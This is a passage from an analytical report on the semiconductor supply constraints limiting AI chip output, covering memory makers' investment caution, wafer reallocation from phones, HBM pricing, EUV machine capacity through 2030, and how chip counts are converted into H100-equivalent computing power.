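SK Hynix plans to spend 1,100 trillion won, about $710 billion, at three South Korean sites over the coming decades (Wang, 2026, *SK Hynix accelerates Yongin fab timeline by 12 years*). It now aims to finish all four Yongin factories by 2033 instead of 2045, but has warned that even this would not meet projected demand for AI memory. Micron has also raised its spending, but has said that it can supply only about half to two-thirds of what some key customers want.

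### Why suppliers hold back

One reason chipmakers don't build much more, even with demand this far ahead of supply, is the risk of overbuilding, which the shortfall formula can also estimate. If suppliers plan for demand to double every year and it grows by only 50%, a factory with a three-year delay will open with demand for just 42% of its capacity. With a one-year delay, the figure is 75%. The inputs that are slowest to expand are therefore also the riskiest to overbuild, so their makers have the most reason to be careful.

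Memory companies are still wary after their losses in 2023. Ben Bajarin, an analyst at Creative Strategies, says in Tom's Hardware's *A deeper look at the tightened chipmaking supply chain* that chipmakers fear that in seven or eight years they will be left with capacity they can't use. They can't infer much about demand in 2033 from a shortage in 2026.

Suppliers also have reason to distrust the orders they receive. Suppose a buyer uses 100 units a month and the wait for delivery lengthens from six months to eight. To keep its supply steady, the buyer must have 800 units on order instead of 600, so it orders 200 extra units although it uses no more than before. Buyers who fear rationing may also place the same order with two suppliers. When the wait shortens again, they cancel the extra orders. Each company bases its own orders on the exaggerated ones it receives, so the swings get bigger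 further from the final customer, a pattern economists call the bullwhip effect.

The same TSMC executive estimated that demand for chipmaking equipment in July 2026 was 1.9 times its level at the end of 2025. Some of the increase must come from the factories now under construction, but some may come from buyers ordering earlier because tools take longer to arrive. An equipment maker can't easily tell the two apart. Stacy Rasgon, an analyst at Bernstein, told Tom's Hardware that most chip executives have "precisely zero" real visibility of demand.

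Research suggests that good forecasts of chip sales are possible one quarter ahead, with or without inside knowledge. *Human Vs. Machines* (Steinmeister and Pauly, 2024) compared forecasts from World Semiconductor Trade Statistics, an industry body that polls experts at chip companies, with those of statistical and machine-learning models across 110 product categories. The experts did well against models that had the same sales history, but the models did better once they also had the most recent data. A company planning a factory needs a forecast for at least three years ahead, which is much harder and which the study did not test.

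Patel describes how caution accumulates along the supply chain. AI developers know how much computing power they want, Nvidia plans for a little less, and Nvidia's suppliers plan for less again, in some cases half. If three companies in a row each build for 85% of what their customer asks for, the last builds for 61% of the original order. Each company may be acting sensibly, since the orders it receives probably are exaggerated, but cutting an order that isn't exaggerated creates a real shortage.

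TSMC's caution also affects how it allocates wafers. According to Patel, the company was more eager to give Amazon capacity for Graviton server processors than for Trainium accelerators, because it expects steadier growth from processors. TSMC also worries about weak consumer demand. In October 2026 Wei said the company was planning prudently for 2027, citing rising component prices and economic uncertainty, according to Exame's *TSMC tem lucro recorde com IA* (2026).

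### What persuades suppliers to build

Customers can make expansion safer for suppliers by taking on some of the risk. Suppose a unit of capacity costs c a year whether or not it runs, and earns m a year above its running costs when it does. A supplier should build it if the chance of using it is greater than c ÷ m. If c is 40 and m is 100, the chance must be above 40%. Suppose the customer also pays a deposit, d, that counts towards its purchases, and loses it if it doesn't buy. The required chance falls to (c − d) ÷ (m − d). A deposit of 20 lowers it from 40% to 25%, and a deposit of 40 removes the supplier's risk.

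The numbers are invented, but chip designers do gain far more from extra capacity than their suppliers do. The logic dies account for only about 3% of a B200's price, so TSMC receives only a small part of the value that an extra wafer creates. Nvidia can therefore afford to pay TSMC to take a risk that TSMC would otherwise refuse.

Nvidia has used this advantage. Patel says it placed non-cancellable orders, and in some cases may have paid deposits, much earlier than Google or Amazon. By early 2026 Nvidia had about $90 billion of long-term contracts and was negotiating three-year deals with the memory companies. Google asked TSMC for more capacity later, after demand for its models jumped, and learned that it could get perhaps 5% to 10% more in 2026. Patel inferred this from data on wafer orders and data centres, so the motives are partly guesswork, but the order of events would explain why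 Nvidia received most of the N3 wafers used for accelerators.

Contracts like these protect a supplier only while they last. SK Hynix's long-term agreements mainly cover 2027 and 2028, but Y2's first cleanroom does not open until June 2029. The company justifies the new factories with a forecast by the research firm Omdia that demand for DRAM and flash memory will grow by 19% a year until 2030. For HBM alone, SK Hynix cited growth of 33% a year. If HBM demand grows by 50% a year instead, a supplier that planned three years ahead for 33% growth will again face demand 43% above its capacity.

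## How much capacity can move from phones and computers to AI?

The fastest way to raise accelerator output is to reallocate wafers that would have gone to phones and computers. TSMC can switch an N3 line from a phone chip to an accelerator without a new building, so the first extra accelerators can be ready in five to six months rather than several years.

Reallocation gives a one-time gain, because a wafer that already goes to AI cannot be moved there again. If AI products take a share s of a node's wafers, reallocation can multiply their supply by at most 1/s. SemiAnalysis expects AI's share of N3 to rise from just under 60% in 2026 to 86% in 2027, which by itself would give AI products about 43% more wafers. After that, moving every remaining phone and PC wafer to AI would add another 16%.

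Patel claims that little capacity is left to move, partly because Nvidia is now the largest customer of both TSMC and SK Hynix. The claim will be nearly true of N3 by 2027, but it is less true of memory, where most wafers still go to products other than HBM. Patel also expects falling phone sales to free up DRAM for AI chips.

### Moving phone wafers

Chiam and colleagues put smartphone makers' demand for N3 at 437,000 wafers in 2026. The phone companies had ordered expecting sales to grow by a few per cent, but by March there were signs that sales would fall by 10% or more. The table compares the 25% shift to accelerators with a 5% shift. Chips per wafer is the number of extra chips divided by the number of wafers.

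| Share of phone wafers moved | Wafers | Extra Rubin GPUs | Rubins per wafer | Extra TPU v7s | TPUs per wafer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 21,850 | 0.1 million | 4.6 | 0.3 million | 13.7 |
| 25% | 109,250 | 0.7 million | 6.4 | 1.5 million | 13.7 |

Rounding explains the apparent disagreement between the two Rubin rows. The 0.1 million for the 5% shift could be anything up to 0.15 million before rounding. The 0.7 million for the 25% shift implies 5.9 to 6.9 Rubins per wafer, and at that rate the 5% shift would make 0.13 to 0.15 million. Multiplying the rounded 0.1 million by five would give 0.5 million for the 25% shift, well short of SemiAnalysis's 0.7 million.

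Patel estimates that a gigawatt of Rubin data centres needs about 55,000 N3 wafers, so the 25% shift would supply enough wafers for roughly two gigawatts. Patel expects the United States to add about 20 gigawatts of data-centre capacity in 2026.

Those extra dies are useless without memory and packaging. Patel's figures also imply about three DRAM wafers for every N3 wafer, so the 25% shift would need around 340,000 DRAM wafers, including some for the ordinary memory in the same racks. That is nearly two months of Samsung's HBM production in 2026, which 卜 (2026), in *三星：明年HBM将占DRAM产能近30%，传统内存供应或进一步收紧*, puts at about 180,000 wafers a month. TSMC may also have no spare packaging capacity for unexpected wafers.

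TSMC can free some N3 wafers without cutting phone production. Patel says Apple has traditionally ordered about 10% more than it needs and cut back during the year, so TSMC could decline the surplus. Apple is also moving its newest chips to N2. Patel also says TSMC earns higher margins on AI chips than on phone chips, which gives it a reason to shift capacity to AI.

### How much ordinary memory HBM displaces

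HBM and ordinary DRAM compete for the same wafers, but a wafer of HBM holds far fewer bits. Vertical holes and the circuits that drive a very wide connection take up area on each HBM die, and stacking the dies lowers the yield. Chiam and colleagues estimate that a bit of HBM uses about three times the wafer area of a bit of ordinary DRAM. They expect the ratio to approach four with HBM4, which doubles the width of each stack's connection to 2,048 bits, and to rise further with HBM4E.

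TrendForce's estimates allow a check. If HBM takes a share w of DRAM wafers and supplies a share b of the bits, the ratio is:

(w ÷ b) ÷ ((1 − w) ÷ (1 − b))

The shares come from TrendForce's *Tight DRAM Supply Gives Suppliers Greater Pricing Power in HBM* (2026).

| Year | HBM's share of DRAM wafers | HBM's share of DRAM bits | Implied ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 18% | 8% | 2.5 |
| 2026 | 22% | 9% | 2.9 |
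| 2027 | 30% | 13% | 2.9 |

The 2027 ratio could be between 2.7 and 3.1 because of rounding. These figures therefore support a ratio of about three but not a rise to four, even though TrendForce expects HBM4 to be mainstream in 2027.

The ratio determines how much HBM the industry gets when consumers buy fewer phones and computers. Chiam and colleagues calculated how much DRAM a fall in consumer device shipments would release in 2026. The last two columns of the table convert that DRAM into HBM for chips with 288 gigabytes each, ignoring packaging losses.

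| Fall in consumer shipments | DRAM released (billion gigabits) | Share of 2026 DRAM demand | Chips supplied at a ratio of 3 | Chips supplied at a ratio of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11.1 | 3% | 1.6 million | 1.2 million |
| 25% | 27.7 | 7% | 4.0 million | 3.0 million |
| 50% | 55.4 | 14% | 8.0 million | 6.0 million |

Chiam and colleagues say the DRAM released by a 25% fall is equivalent to nearly 80% of the year's HBM demand. That is correct in bits, but the same wafers would make only 20% to 27% of the year's HBM. This would still be more than enough for the 0.7 million Rubins in the larger logic scenario, which would need the DRAM from a fall of only about 4% to 6%.

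The chip counts in the table are upper limits, because little of the released memory is likely to become HBM. SemiAnalysis expected a fall of 10% to 15% and thought that Samsung had already planned for one, so only a larger fall would release memory that suppliers had not yet assigned. Servers also need more ordinary DRAM. Nvidia planned to give each processor in its Rubin racks 1,536 gigabytes, three times as much as in the previous generation, but has since cut this amount. Chiam and colleagues expect growth in server demand to more than offset weaker demand for phones and PCs over two years.

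The scenarios also assume that memory demand falls in proportion to the number of devices. Patel expects cheap phones, which contain less memory, to account for most of the lost sales. A 25% fall in units would then reduce DRAM demand by less than 7%.

Memory makers are already moving wafers to HBM. A Samsung executive, Kim Taewoo, expects HBM to take nearly 30% of the industry's DRAM wafers in 2027, up from about 20%. According to Korean industry estimates, Samsung's own HBM production will rise to about 250,000 wafers a month. If total wafers stayed the same, ordinary DRAM's share would fall from 80% to 70%, a loss of one-eighth. 卜 suggests that the squeeze on ordinary DRAM could be two to three times the change in HBM's share, but this misreads the ratio of three, which means that a wafer yields about a third as many bits of HBM as of ordinary DRAM. The ratio reduces how much HBM the industry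 gains, not how much ordinary DRAM it keeps.

### Why HBM stopped paying better

Memory makers used to earn more from a wafer of HBM than from a wafer of ordinary DRAM, which gave them an incentive to switch production to HBM. By the first quarter of 2026 this had reversed, and a wafer of server modules using DDR5, the current standard for ordinary memory, brought in more revenue and profit than a wafer of HBM. Suppliers and customers set HBM prices a year at a time, and Nvidia opened its talks for 2026 in May 2025, when buyers still had more bargaining power, according to TrendForce's *Higher DDR5 Profitability Intensifies Capacity Crowding, Strengthening HBM3e Pricing Momentum in 2026* (2025). Ordinary DRAM prices rose sharply after those talks began.

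If HBM uses three times the wafer area per bit, it has to sell for three times the price per bit to earn the same revenue per wafer as ordinary DRAM. *삼성전자 HBM, 내년 '1위' 올라서나…10월 가격 협상도 주도* (권, 2026) reports that TrendForce puts the average HBM price in 2026 at $1.74 per gigabit, or about $14 per gigabyte. At that price, ordinary DRAM brings in more per wafer once it sells for more than $4.60 per gigabyte. Patel's rough figures for phone memory are $3 to $4 before the shortage and $12 in March 2026.

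TrendForce expects HBM's average price to rise by 121% in 2027, to $3.84 per gigabit. The memory in a 288-gigabyte chip would then cost about $8,800 instead of $4,000. Part of the increase comes from the shift to newer, more expensive generations. Even so, if ordinary DRAM still sold for $12 per gigabyte, HBM would need to reach $4.50 per gigabit to match it. According to The Tribune's *Samsung’s HBM prices tipped to more than double in 2027* (2026), Samsung has reportedly asked for a price in the mid-to-upper $4 range for HBM4, which is about what this simple calculation predicts.

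The calculation uses a round number for phone memory and leaves out the cost of stacking, which raises the price suppliers need to charge for HBM. It also assumes that suppliers care only about this year's revenue per wafer, but they may value long-term relationships with Nvidia and Google more.

### Designing around the shortage

Designers can also use less of the scarce parts in each AI chip, for example by choosing memory stacks of eight dies instead of twelve. A stack of either height needs one base die, the bottom layer that handles signals, so TrendForce expects the shorter stacks to cost 10% to 20% more per gigabit, according to UDN's *HBM供應吃緊 上修2027年價格展望 預估ASP年增達121%* (2026). A designer who gives up a third of the memory would therefore save only 20% to 27% of its cost, which suggests that making limited supply last matters at least as much as saving money.

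Nvidia's motive is less clear. TrendForce's *DRAM Supply to Remain Tight in 2027* (2026) describes faster memory connections as Nvidia's main goal for Rubin Ultra and a larger number of GPUs as its second. It also reports that Nvidia has halved the ordinary memory on its next Vera Rubin boards because the company expects that memory to stay scarce through 2027.

A more radical option is to replace HBM with ordinary DRAM, which would give three to four times as many bits per wafer but much less bandwidth. Memory connects along the edge of the logic die, where space is limited. Patel calculates that one HBM4 stack delivers about 2.5 terabytes per second, while DDR5 in the same space delivers 64 to 128 gigabytes per second, or 20 to 40 times less. Most of the logic would then be idle while it waited for data. AI developers could sell slower and cheaper answers, but Patel thinks few customers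 want them.

Older nodes offer more wafers for logic. Patel's interviewer argued that Nvidia's B100 does only about three times as much arithmetic as its 7 nm A100 in the same number format, and that part of the gain comes from better design, so a modern chip made on a 7 nm line might lose only about half its performance. Patel replied that large models run across many chips, and that data moves at tens of terabytes per second within a chip but only about one terabyte per second between chips. A chip with fewer transistors must send more of its data over the slower links. As evidence, Patel said that Blackwell serves some models about 20 times as fast as Hopper, far more than the difference in arithmetic suggests.

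That comparison is weak evidence about older nodes, because Hopper and Blackwell both use the N5 family. The gap between them comes from memory, networking and packaging, and Patel accepts that designers could bring some of those improvements to 7 nm. The stronger objection to using older nodes is that a weaker chip still needs HBM and packaging, and probably more of both for the same useful work. Older nodes could therefore ease a shortage of logic wafers but would worsen a memory shortage.

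Other manufacturers can take some of TSMC's work. Samsung makes an inference chip for Nvidia and is due to make Tesla's AI5 and AI6. Amkor has packaged H200s that Nvidia meant for China. Intel's EMIB packaging, which Amazon and Google are adopting, uses small silicon bridges inside the substrate instead of a large interposer. These alternatives add capacity, but each new package still needs HBM.

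### Phones, PCs and memory prices in late 2026

Consumer sales have fallen by more than SemiAnalysis expected. The market research firm IDC reports that phone shipments in the third quarter of 2026 fell 22% from a year earlier to 255.3 million, the largest fall in any quarter so far (*Global Smartphone Shipments Drop Record High of 22% in Q3 2026*, 2026). Counterpoint Research estimates a 20% fall (Singh, *Global Smartphone Shipments Hit a New Low with 20% YoY Decline*, 2026). PC shipments fell by 20% according to IDC and 21% according to Omdia (Mynavi News, *世界PC出荷が約20%減、メモリ・SSDの価格高騰が直撃*, 2026).

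Memory is the main reason PC parts cost more. Omdia estimates that the parts for a PC that sold for $699 in early 2025 cost $435 at the time and $699 by the third quarter of 2026. Memory and storage account for $224 of the $264 increase.

If consumer shipments stayed 20% lower for a year, SemiAnalysis's scenarios imply that this would free memory equal to about 6% of DRAM demand. The third-quarter figures probably overstate how much capacity manufacturers have released so far. PC makers stocked up early in the year to get ahead of price rises, so part of the fall came from running down those stocks. IDC also reports that some phone companies have raised their production plans because they expect parts to be scarcer in 2027, which would keep wafers and memory in phones.

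Even less N3 capacity is likely to have been freed, because N3 chips go mostly into expensive phones. In June, IDC forecast that Android shipments would fall by 20% in 2026 but iPhone shipments by only 5.2%, according to FutureFive's *IDC forecasts record smartphone shipment slump in 2026* (2026). If phone makers' use of N3 fell as little as iPhone shipments, that would be close to SemiAnalysis's 5% scenario, which allows about 0.1 million more Rubins. The 25% scenario would probably require TSMC to turn away phone orders, or customers to move to N2 faster than planned.

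Forecasts of the phone market have been poor. In November 2025, IDC expected the market to fall by 0.9% to 5.2% in 2026, but three months later it expected a fall of 12.9% (Kundu, 2026, *Smartphone sales are expected to drop 13% worldwide amid memory crunch*). SemiAnalysis gave two very different figures in March 2026. Chiam and colleagues assumed that consumer shipments would fall by 10% to 15%, while Patel said that phone sales might drop by 27%, from 1.1 billion to 800 million. Even the worst quarter on record was equivalent to about a billion phones a year, so 800 million now looks too low.

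Memory prices are still rising, but more slowly. TrendForce expects contract prices for ordinary DRAM to rise by 10% to 15% in the fourth quarter of 2026, partly because PC and phone makers are close to the most they can pay, according to UDN's *TrendForce：北美CSP追加訂單驅動 第3季DRAM產業營收季增24.5%* (2026). Price ceilings in long-term agreements also cover nearly half of purchases. For 2027, TrendForce forecasts quarterly increases of 5% to 10%, then 3% to 8%, then 0% to 5% twice, according to EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026). These compound to an increase of 8% to 31% over the year. With HBM prices more than doubling, suppliers would again have a reason to prefer HBM.

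In TrendForce's main scenario, ordinary DRAM prices fall from early 2028, as new factories add supply and server growth slows. In its pessimistic scenario, they fall from the last quarter of 2027, after server makers cut their orders and smaller cloud companies invest less, according to UDN's *需求能見度低、供應鏈轉趨保守 集邦估DRAM合約價明年Q4反轉向下* (2026). Cheaper ordinary DRAM would make it easier to persuade memory companies to produce HBM, but in the pessimistic scenario accelerator customers would also be cutting back.

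## Will the supply of lithography machines cap output by 2030?

Shifting wafers from phones to AI chips and finishing the factories under construction will raise AI chip output for a few years. After that, chipmakers will need more machines, and ASML's EUV machines are among the hardest to make in larger numbers. In March 2026 Patel argued that these machines would be the main limit on AI computing by 2028 or 2029, and that by 2030 they could support about 200 gigawatts of new AI chips a year.

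### From gigawatts to machines

An EUV machine prints one pattern at a time, and each trip of a wafer through the machine counts as one pass. Patel starts from the 55,000 N3 wafers that go into a gigawatt of Rubin data centres and adds about 6,000 N5 wafers and 170,000 DRAM wafers. An N3 wafer goes through around 70 lithography steps, of which 20 use EUV:

55,000 × 20 = 1.1 million passes

Patel estimates a total of roughly 2 million passes. That leaves 0.9 million for the 176,000 N5 and DRAM wafers, or about five passes each.

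The next step is the number of passes one machine can do in a year. Patel assumes 75 wafers an hour and a machine that runs 90% of the time:

75 × 8,760 hours × 0.90 = about 590,000 passes a year

Dividing 2 million by 590,000 gives 3.4 machines per gigawatt, which Patel rounds up to 3.5. Chipmakers already had 250 to 300 EUV machines. Patel expected ASML to make about 70 in 2026, 80 in 2027 and slightly more than 100 a year by the end of the decade, bringing the total to about 700. If all of them were used for AI chips, they could supply 700 ÷ 3.5 = 200 gigawatts a year.

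AI companies' combined plans exceed that total, though no single company's plans do. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wants a gigawatt a week by 2030, about a quarter of the total. Elon Musk has talked of 100 gigawatts a year in space, and Patel thinks Anthropic and Google will each need about as much as OpenAI. Together these come to more than 250 gigawatts a year.

Patel also points out that the three and a half EUV machines needed for a gigawatt of data centre cost about $1.2 billion, while the data centre itself costs about $50 billion. Chipmakers could therefore pay far more for the machines if a higher price would bring them sooner.

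### Changing one input at a time

The table shows how the ceiling changes when Patel's inputs change. It starts from 207 gigawatts instead of 200 because it uses the unrounded figure of 3.4 machines per gigawatt.

| Change | Machines per gigawatt | Ceiling (gigawatts a year) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.4 | 207 |
| Machines run 84% of the time | 3.6 | 193 |
| 160 wafers an hour | 1.6 | 441 |
| 160 wafers an hour, 84% of the time | 1.7 | 412 |
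| 2.5 million passes per gigawatt | 4.2 | 166 |
| 600 machines | 3.4 | 177 |
| AI gets 30% of machine time | 3.4 | 62 |

Uptime hardly matters, because it cannot be much above 90% and factories would not tolerate machines that often broke down. The number of machines matters a little more. Only the speed of the machines and the share of their time spent on AI chips could change the answer by a factor of two or more.

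### How fast is an EUV machine?

Patel's 75 wafers an hour is far below the speeds ASML advertises. ASML's *Strategic report*, part of its 2025 annual report, gives 160 wafers an hour for the older 3600D model and 230 for the current 3800E. The next model, the 3800F, will process 260, according to ASML (2026). Patel said the calculation left out improvements in speed for simplicity.

Lithography machines in factories run more slowly than their ratings, mainly because of the light dose. At very small sizes, random variation in the number of photons landing on each spot of the resist, the wafer's light-sensitive coating, causes defects. Finer patterns therefore need more light per square centimetre and take longer to expose. A more sensitive resist would need less light, but the trade publication Semiconductor Engineering reports that more sensitive resists tend to produce less sharp patterns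 or rougher edges.

The machine's speed is also limited by how much light reaches the wafer. A laser hits droplets of molten tin, which give off EUV light, and mirrors direct that light to the wafer. Each mirror absorbs roughly 40% of the light that reaches it, so less than 5% is left after six mirrors. A more powerful source therefore speeds up every exposure. ASML has demonstrated a 1,000-watt source, about twice as powerful as those Patel describes in current machines. ASML expects it to allow 330 wafers an hour in 2031, too late to affect output in 2030.

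ASML's figures allow a rough test of whether dose explains the low number. At 230 wafers an hour, each wafer takes 15.7 seconds, and at 330 it takes 10.9. If doubling the power halves the exposure time and changes nothing else, exposure now takes about 9.5 seconds and moving the wafer about 6.2. At 75 wafers an hour, each wafer takes 48 seconds. Dose alone could account for that only if chipmakers used more than four times the dose assumed in the advertised speed. Other factors, such as older machines, test exposures and time spent waiting for wafers, must explain some of the gap.

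Another comparison favours Patel's figure, at least for the machines in use today. Patel expects the United States to add 20 gigawatts in 2026. At 2 million passes per gigawatt, this would use 23% to 27% of the capacity of 250 to 300 machines running at 75 wafers an hour, but only 11% to 14% at 160 wafers an hour and 84% uptime. *The Binding Constraint* (Haubert, 2026) summarises a study by the research firm Enverus, which estimates that AI used 20% to 25% of all EUV passes in 2025, closer to the first range. The comparison is rough because the 20 gigawatts are for one country and the two estimates cover different years. Enverus may also have assumed a speed close to 75 wafers an hour.

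It therefore seems reasonable to assume 75 wafers an hour for existing machines and more for new ones. The advertised speed rises from 160 to 230 wafers an hour, and if real speeds rise in proportion, a new machine would process about 108.

### How many machines can ASML make?

ASML has raised its plans since Patel's interview, when he expected its output to get just past 100 machines a year only by the end of the decade. It shipped 44 standard EUV machines in 2025 and expects to ship about 65 in 2026. In July, ASML (2026) said that it planned to add 30% to its capacity in 2027 and was looking into another 30% for 2028, which would bring output to about 85 machines in 2027 and 110 in 2028. In October it was considering perhaps a dozen more for 2028, according to Khaleej Times' *ASML's 'sold out' outlook forces investors to look beyond demand* (2026). If output stays at 110 a year after 2028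 and chipmakers retire no machines, there will be 730 to 780 at the end of 2030.

New machines are also more productive. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, told analysts that the 30% increase in 2027 amounts to about 45% more wafer capacity, because ASML will have stopped making the slow 3600D by then (transcript in Benzinga's *ASML Holding Q2 2026 Earnings Call*, 2026). Upgrades to installed machines add capacity too. ASML (2026) says much of this business is software, which takes little machine time to install. If upgrades made 275 existing machines 10% faster, the gain would equal 27 extra machines, or about five months of ASML's 2026 output.

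Patel doubted that ASML could expand quickly because each of the four main parts of a lithography machine has its own difficult supply chain. Cymer makes the light source in San Diego, a plant in Connecticut makes the stage that carries the mask, and the wafer stage and optics come from Europe. The German company Zeiss makes the most important optics. Patel said each machine needs about 18 mirrors, each with many near-perfect layers, and guessed that fewer than a thousand people at Zeiss work on them.

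ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said in October 2026 that Zeiss and the other suppliers were not the limiting factor. JPMorgan analysts who met Dassen in September had also come away believing that the limit was how fast ASML could assemble the machines (Sterling, in *ASML examining ways it can make more than 110 EUV tools*). Both accounts come from ASML's managers, who want to reassure investors. Still, ASML has raised its targets twice since April, which would have been hard if its suppliers could not keep up.

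Cleanroom space will limit ASML's output more after 2028. ASML can reach 110 machines a year by using its existing cleanrooms more efficiently, but the first phase of its new campus in the Netherlands will not be ready until 2029. Customers also wait more than a year for delivery after ordering, according to *AI demand for chipmaking tools may outpace supply in next 2 years* (Jacob, 2026). Chipmakers therefore have to order machines by about 2028 to use them for chips sold in 2030.

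ASML's past plans are a reason for caution. In November 2022, it planned to be able to make 90 EUV machines a year by 2025 or 2026, according to Evertiq's *ASLM plans to adjust capacity to meet future demand*. It shipped half that many in 2025. Weak orders during the 2023 memory slump probably explain much of the shortfall.

In October ASML said that its planned output would not fully meet demand in 2027 or 2028. Han Dieperink, chief investment officer at Aureus, a wealth manager that owns ASML shares, told Khaleej Times that "ASML itself is now the bottleneck". But TSMC said in July that it did not expect equipment supply to hold back its expansion. Both statements can be true if TSMC ordered early and the shortage falls on memory makers and newer customers. Equipment orders can exaggerate real need, as described earlier, but ASML now demands down payments that Dassen called "enough to hurt"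 a customer who cancels. It has also held off on accepting orders for 2029 and 2030, partly to avoid committing all its output to the customers who ask first.

### What phones, PCs and ordinary memory will use

AI chips will not get all the machines, so a more realistic calculation assumes that other products keep the machine time they have now and AI chips get all the time on the machines ASML adds.

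Machines shipped in 2030 would add little to that year's output, because it takes months to install them and then to turn wafers into accelerators. ASML would ship about 370 machines from 2026 to 2029 if it meets its targets and makes 110 in 2029. At 3.4 machines per gigawatt, those could support 109 gigawatts a year. Adding the 20 gigawatts of 2026 gives about 130 gigawatts in 2030. If the new machines run at 108 wafers an hour instead of 75, the total is nearly 180.

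Enverus expects much lower output, with a base case of 25 gigawatts of AI chips produced in 2030 and a range of 18 to 35. It expects AI's share of EUV passes to reach only about 30%. At that share, all the world's EUV machines together could support about 83 gigawatts, well under half of Patel's ceiling. Enverus sells the full study to subscribers, so outsiders cannot see how many passes it assumes per gigawatt. Enverus may also count only the power the chips draw, while Patel counts the whole data centre.

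Even so, Haubert's figures look low. The base case for 2030 is only a little more than Patel expects the United States alone to add in 2026. The 30% share also seems too low given ASML's plans. If the number of machines grows from 275 to 700 and AI gets 30% of their time, the machine time left for everything else would more than double, while phone and PC sales are falling. Newer phone chips and ordinary DRAM use more EUV per wafer, so other products will need some of that extra time, but probably not all of it.

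### More computing per wafer

A ceiling in gigawatts is a limit on electricity use, which is a poor measure of computing power. Patel's figures imply that each N3 wafer ends up in equipment that draws about 18 kilowatts. If a new chip did twice as much arithmetic per wafer with the same power, the ceiling in gigawatts would stay the same but the computing power would double. If the chip instead did the same arithmetic per wafer with half the power, a gigawatt would take twice as many wafers, so the ceiling in gigawatts would halve even though the lithography machines supported as much computing as before.

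Better chip designs can therefore increase AI computing far beyond what Patel's calculation might suggest without raising the limit on wafers, so it is safer to state the limit in passes. At Patel's speed, 700 machines can do about 414 million passes a year.

### Using fewer EUV passes

Chipmakers could also use less EUV per wafer. ASML's newest machines, called High-NA, gather light over a wider angle and print finer lines. ASML reports that customers have replaced three EUV masks with one on some layers, and cut the related process steps from about 100 to 10. According to Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026), Samsung plans to use High-NA machines for volume DRAM production in 2028, but TSMC, which makes most accelerator logic, does not plan to use them until 2030 or 2031. By 2030, High-NA machines could save some EUV passes on memory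 but very few on logic.

A less attractive option is to use older deep-ultraviolet machines, which can print some fine layers by exposing them several times. Chipmakers already do this for layers where it is cheaper. ASML expects to make about 130 of the most advanced of these machines in 2026 and plans to increase that capacity by 30% in 2027. The extra steps take up cleanroom space and factory time, but a chipmaker that could not get EUV machines would probably accept this.

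For now, though, DRAM makers are using more EUV. According to Benzinga's transcript, Fouquet told analysts that they are replacing multiple exposures on older machines with single EUV exposures because it costs less. Each additional EUV pass per DRAM wafer adds 170,000 passes per gigawatt and lowers the ceiling by about 8%. Three more passes per wafer would bring the total to 2.5 million per gigawatt, for which the table gives a ceiling of 166 gigawatts.

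### Could demand fall short first?

The EUV limit matters only if chipmakers sell enough AI chips to reach it. Starting from 20 gigawatts in 2026, growth of 50% a year would lead to about 100 gigawatts in 2030, which the machines could supply without taking time from other products. Doubling every year would lead to 320 gigawatts, far more than Patel's ceiling. Reaching the 130 to 180 gigawatts calculated above would take growth of about 60% to 73% a year.

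Those rates are high but not absurd. Shortages of memory, packaging, factory space or money could stop the industry from reaching them. Janardan Menon, an analyst at Jefferies, told Khaleej Times that investors doubt the very high expectations for 2028 and 2029, and named financing and electricity for data centres as concerns. If demand weakened, chipmakers would order fewer machines, lowering the ceiling on output.

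Patel's 200 gigawatts is best read as an upper bound, not a forecast, because it assumes that all EUV machines are used for AI chips and that buyers want all the chips. The bound is approximate, since faster machines could push it well past 200. A range of 130 to 180 gigawatts is a better estimate of the output at which EUV machines would start to limit AI chip production in 2030, though the industry might never reach it.

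## How does a number of chips become a forecast of computing power?

A capacity model ends with a number of chips, and some chips do far more computing than others. Nvidia's B300 can do about 17 times as many operations per second as the H20, its weaker chip for China. Forecasters therefore multiply the number of chips of each type by that type's speed and add the result to the computing power that already exists:

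Computing power at year end = computing power at the start + Σ (chips added × operations per second per chip) − computing power of retired chips

The total is a stock, and the yearly addition is a flow.

### H100-equivalents

The usual unit is the H100-equivalent, or H100e. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* divides the peak number of operations a chip can do each second on 8-bit numbers by the H100's. Google's TPU v7 can do about 2.3 times as many as an H100, so one million TPU v7s have a capacity of about 2.3 million H100e. An 8-bit number is eight binary digits long. Shorter numbers are less exact but quicker to process, and the major AI developers now widely use 8-bit numbers to train and run models.

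Definitions vary a little. In *Compute Forecast*, the part of the AI 2027 scenario about computing power, Dean (2025) multiplies operations per second by the length of the numbers. This usually gives similar ratios, because most chips do twice as many operations when the numbers are half as long. Dean also leaves out chips with less than about a quarter of an H100's performance, which would exclude the H20.

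The table shows the conversion for Nvidia, using estimates from Epoch AI's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*.

| Chip | H100e per chip | Chips sold, Q3 2024 | H100e, Q3 2024 | Chips sold, Q3 2025 | H100e, Q3 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 and H200 | 1.00 | 791,300 | 791,300 | 126,800 | 126,800 |
| H20 | 0.15 | 274,500 | 41,100 | 17,200 | 2,600 |
| B200 | 2.53 | 0 | 0 | 347,000 | 876,800 |
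| B300 | 2.53 | 0 | 0 | 541,100 | 1,367,000 |
| Total | | 1,065,800 | 832,400 | 1,032,100 | 2,373,200 |

Nvidia sold 3% fewer chips than a year earlier but 2.9 times as much computing power.

Epoch AI doesn't subtract retired chips, but this makes little difference while sales grow quickly. If sales grow by a factor g every year, chips more than T years old make up 1 ÷ g^T of all computing power ever sold. At the recent growth rate of about 2.5 times a year, that is 6% for chips more than three years old and 1% for chips more than five years old. Older chips are also a small share in the sales data. The Nvidia and Google chips that Epoch AI counts for 2022 come to about 280,000 H100e, or 1.4% of the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025.

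Retirements would matter much more in a slowdown. If sales grew by only 50% a year for long enough, 13% of the total would be more than five years old and 30% would be more than three. A forecast for the 2030s therefore needs an assumption about chip lifetimes, and people in the industry disagree about how long chips last.

### Silicon area and performance per area

Factories can add computing power by making more silicon or by getting more operations out of each square millimetre. Capacity models forecast the first, while the second depends on chip designers and on new process nodes. Dean multiplies the two, with silicon area growing by 1.65 times a year and performance per area by 1.35:

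1.65 × 1.35 = about 2.2 times as much computing power made each year

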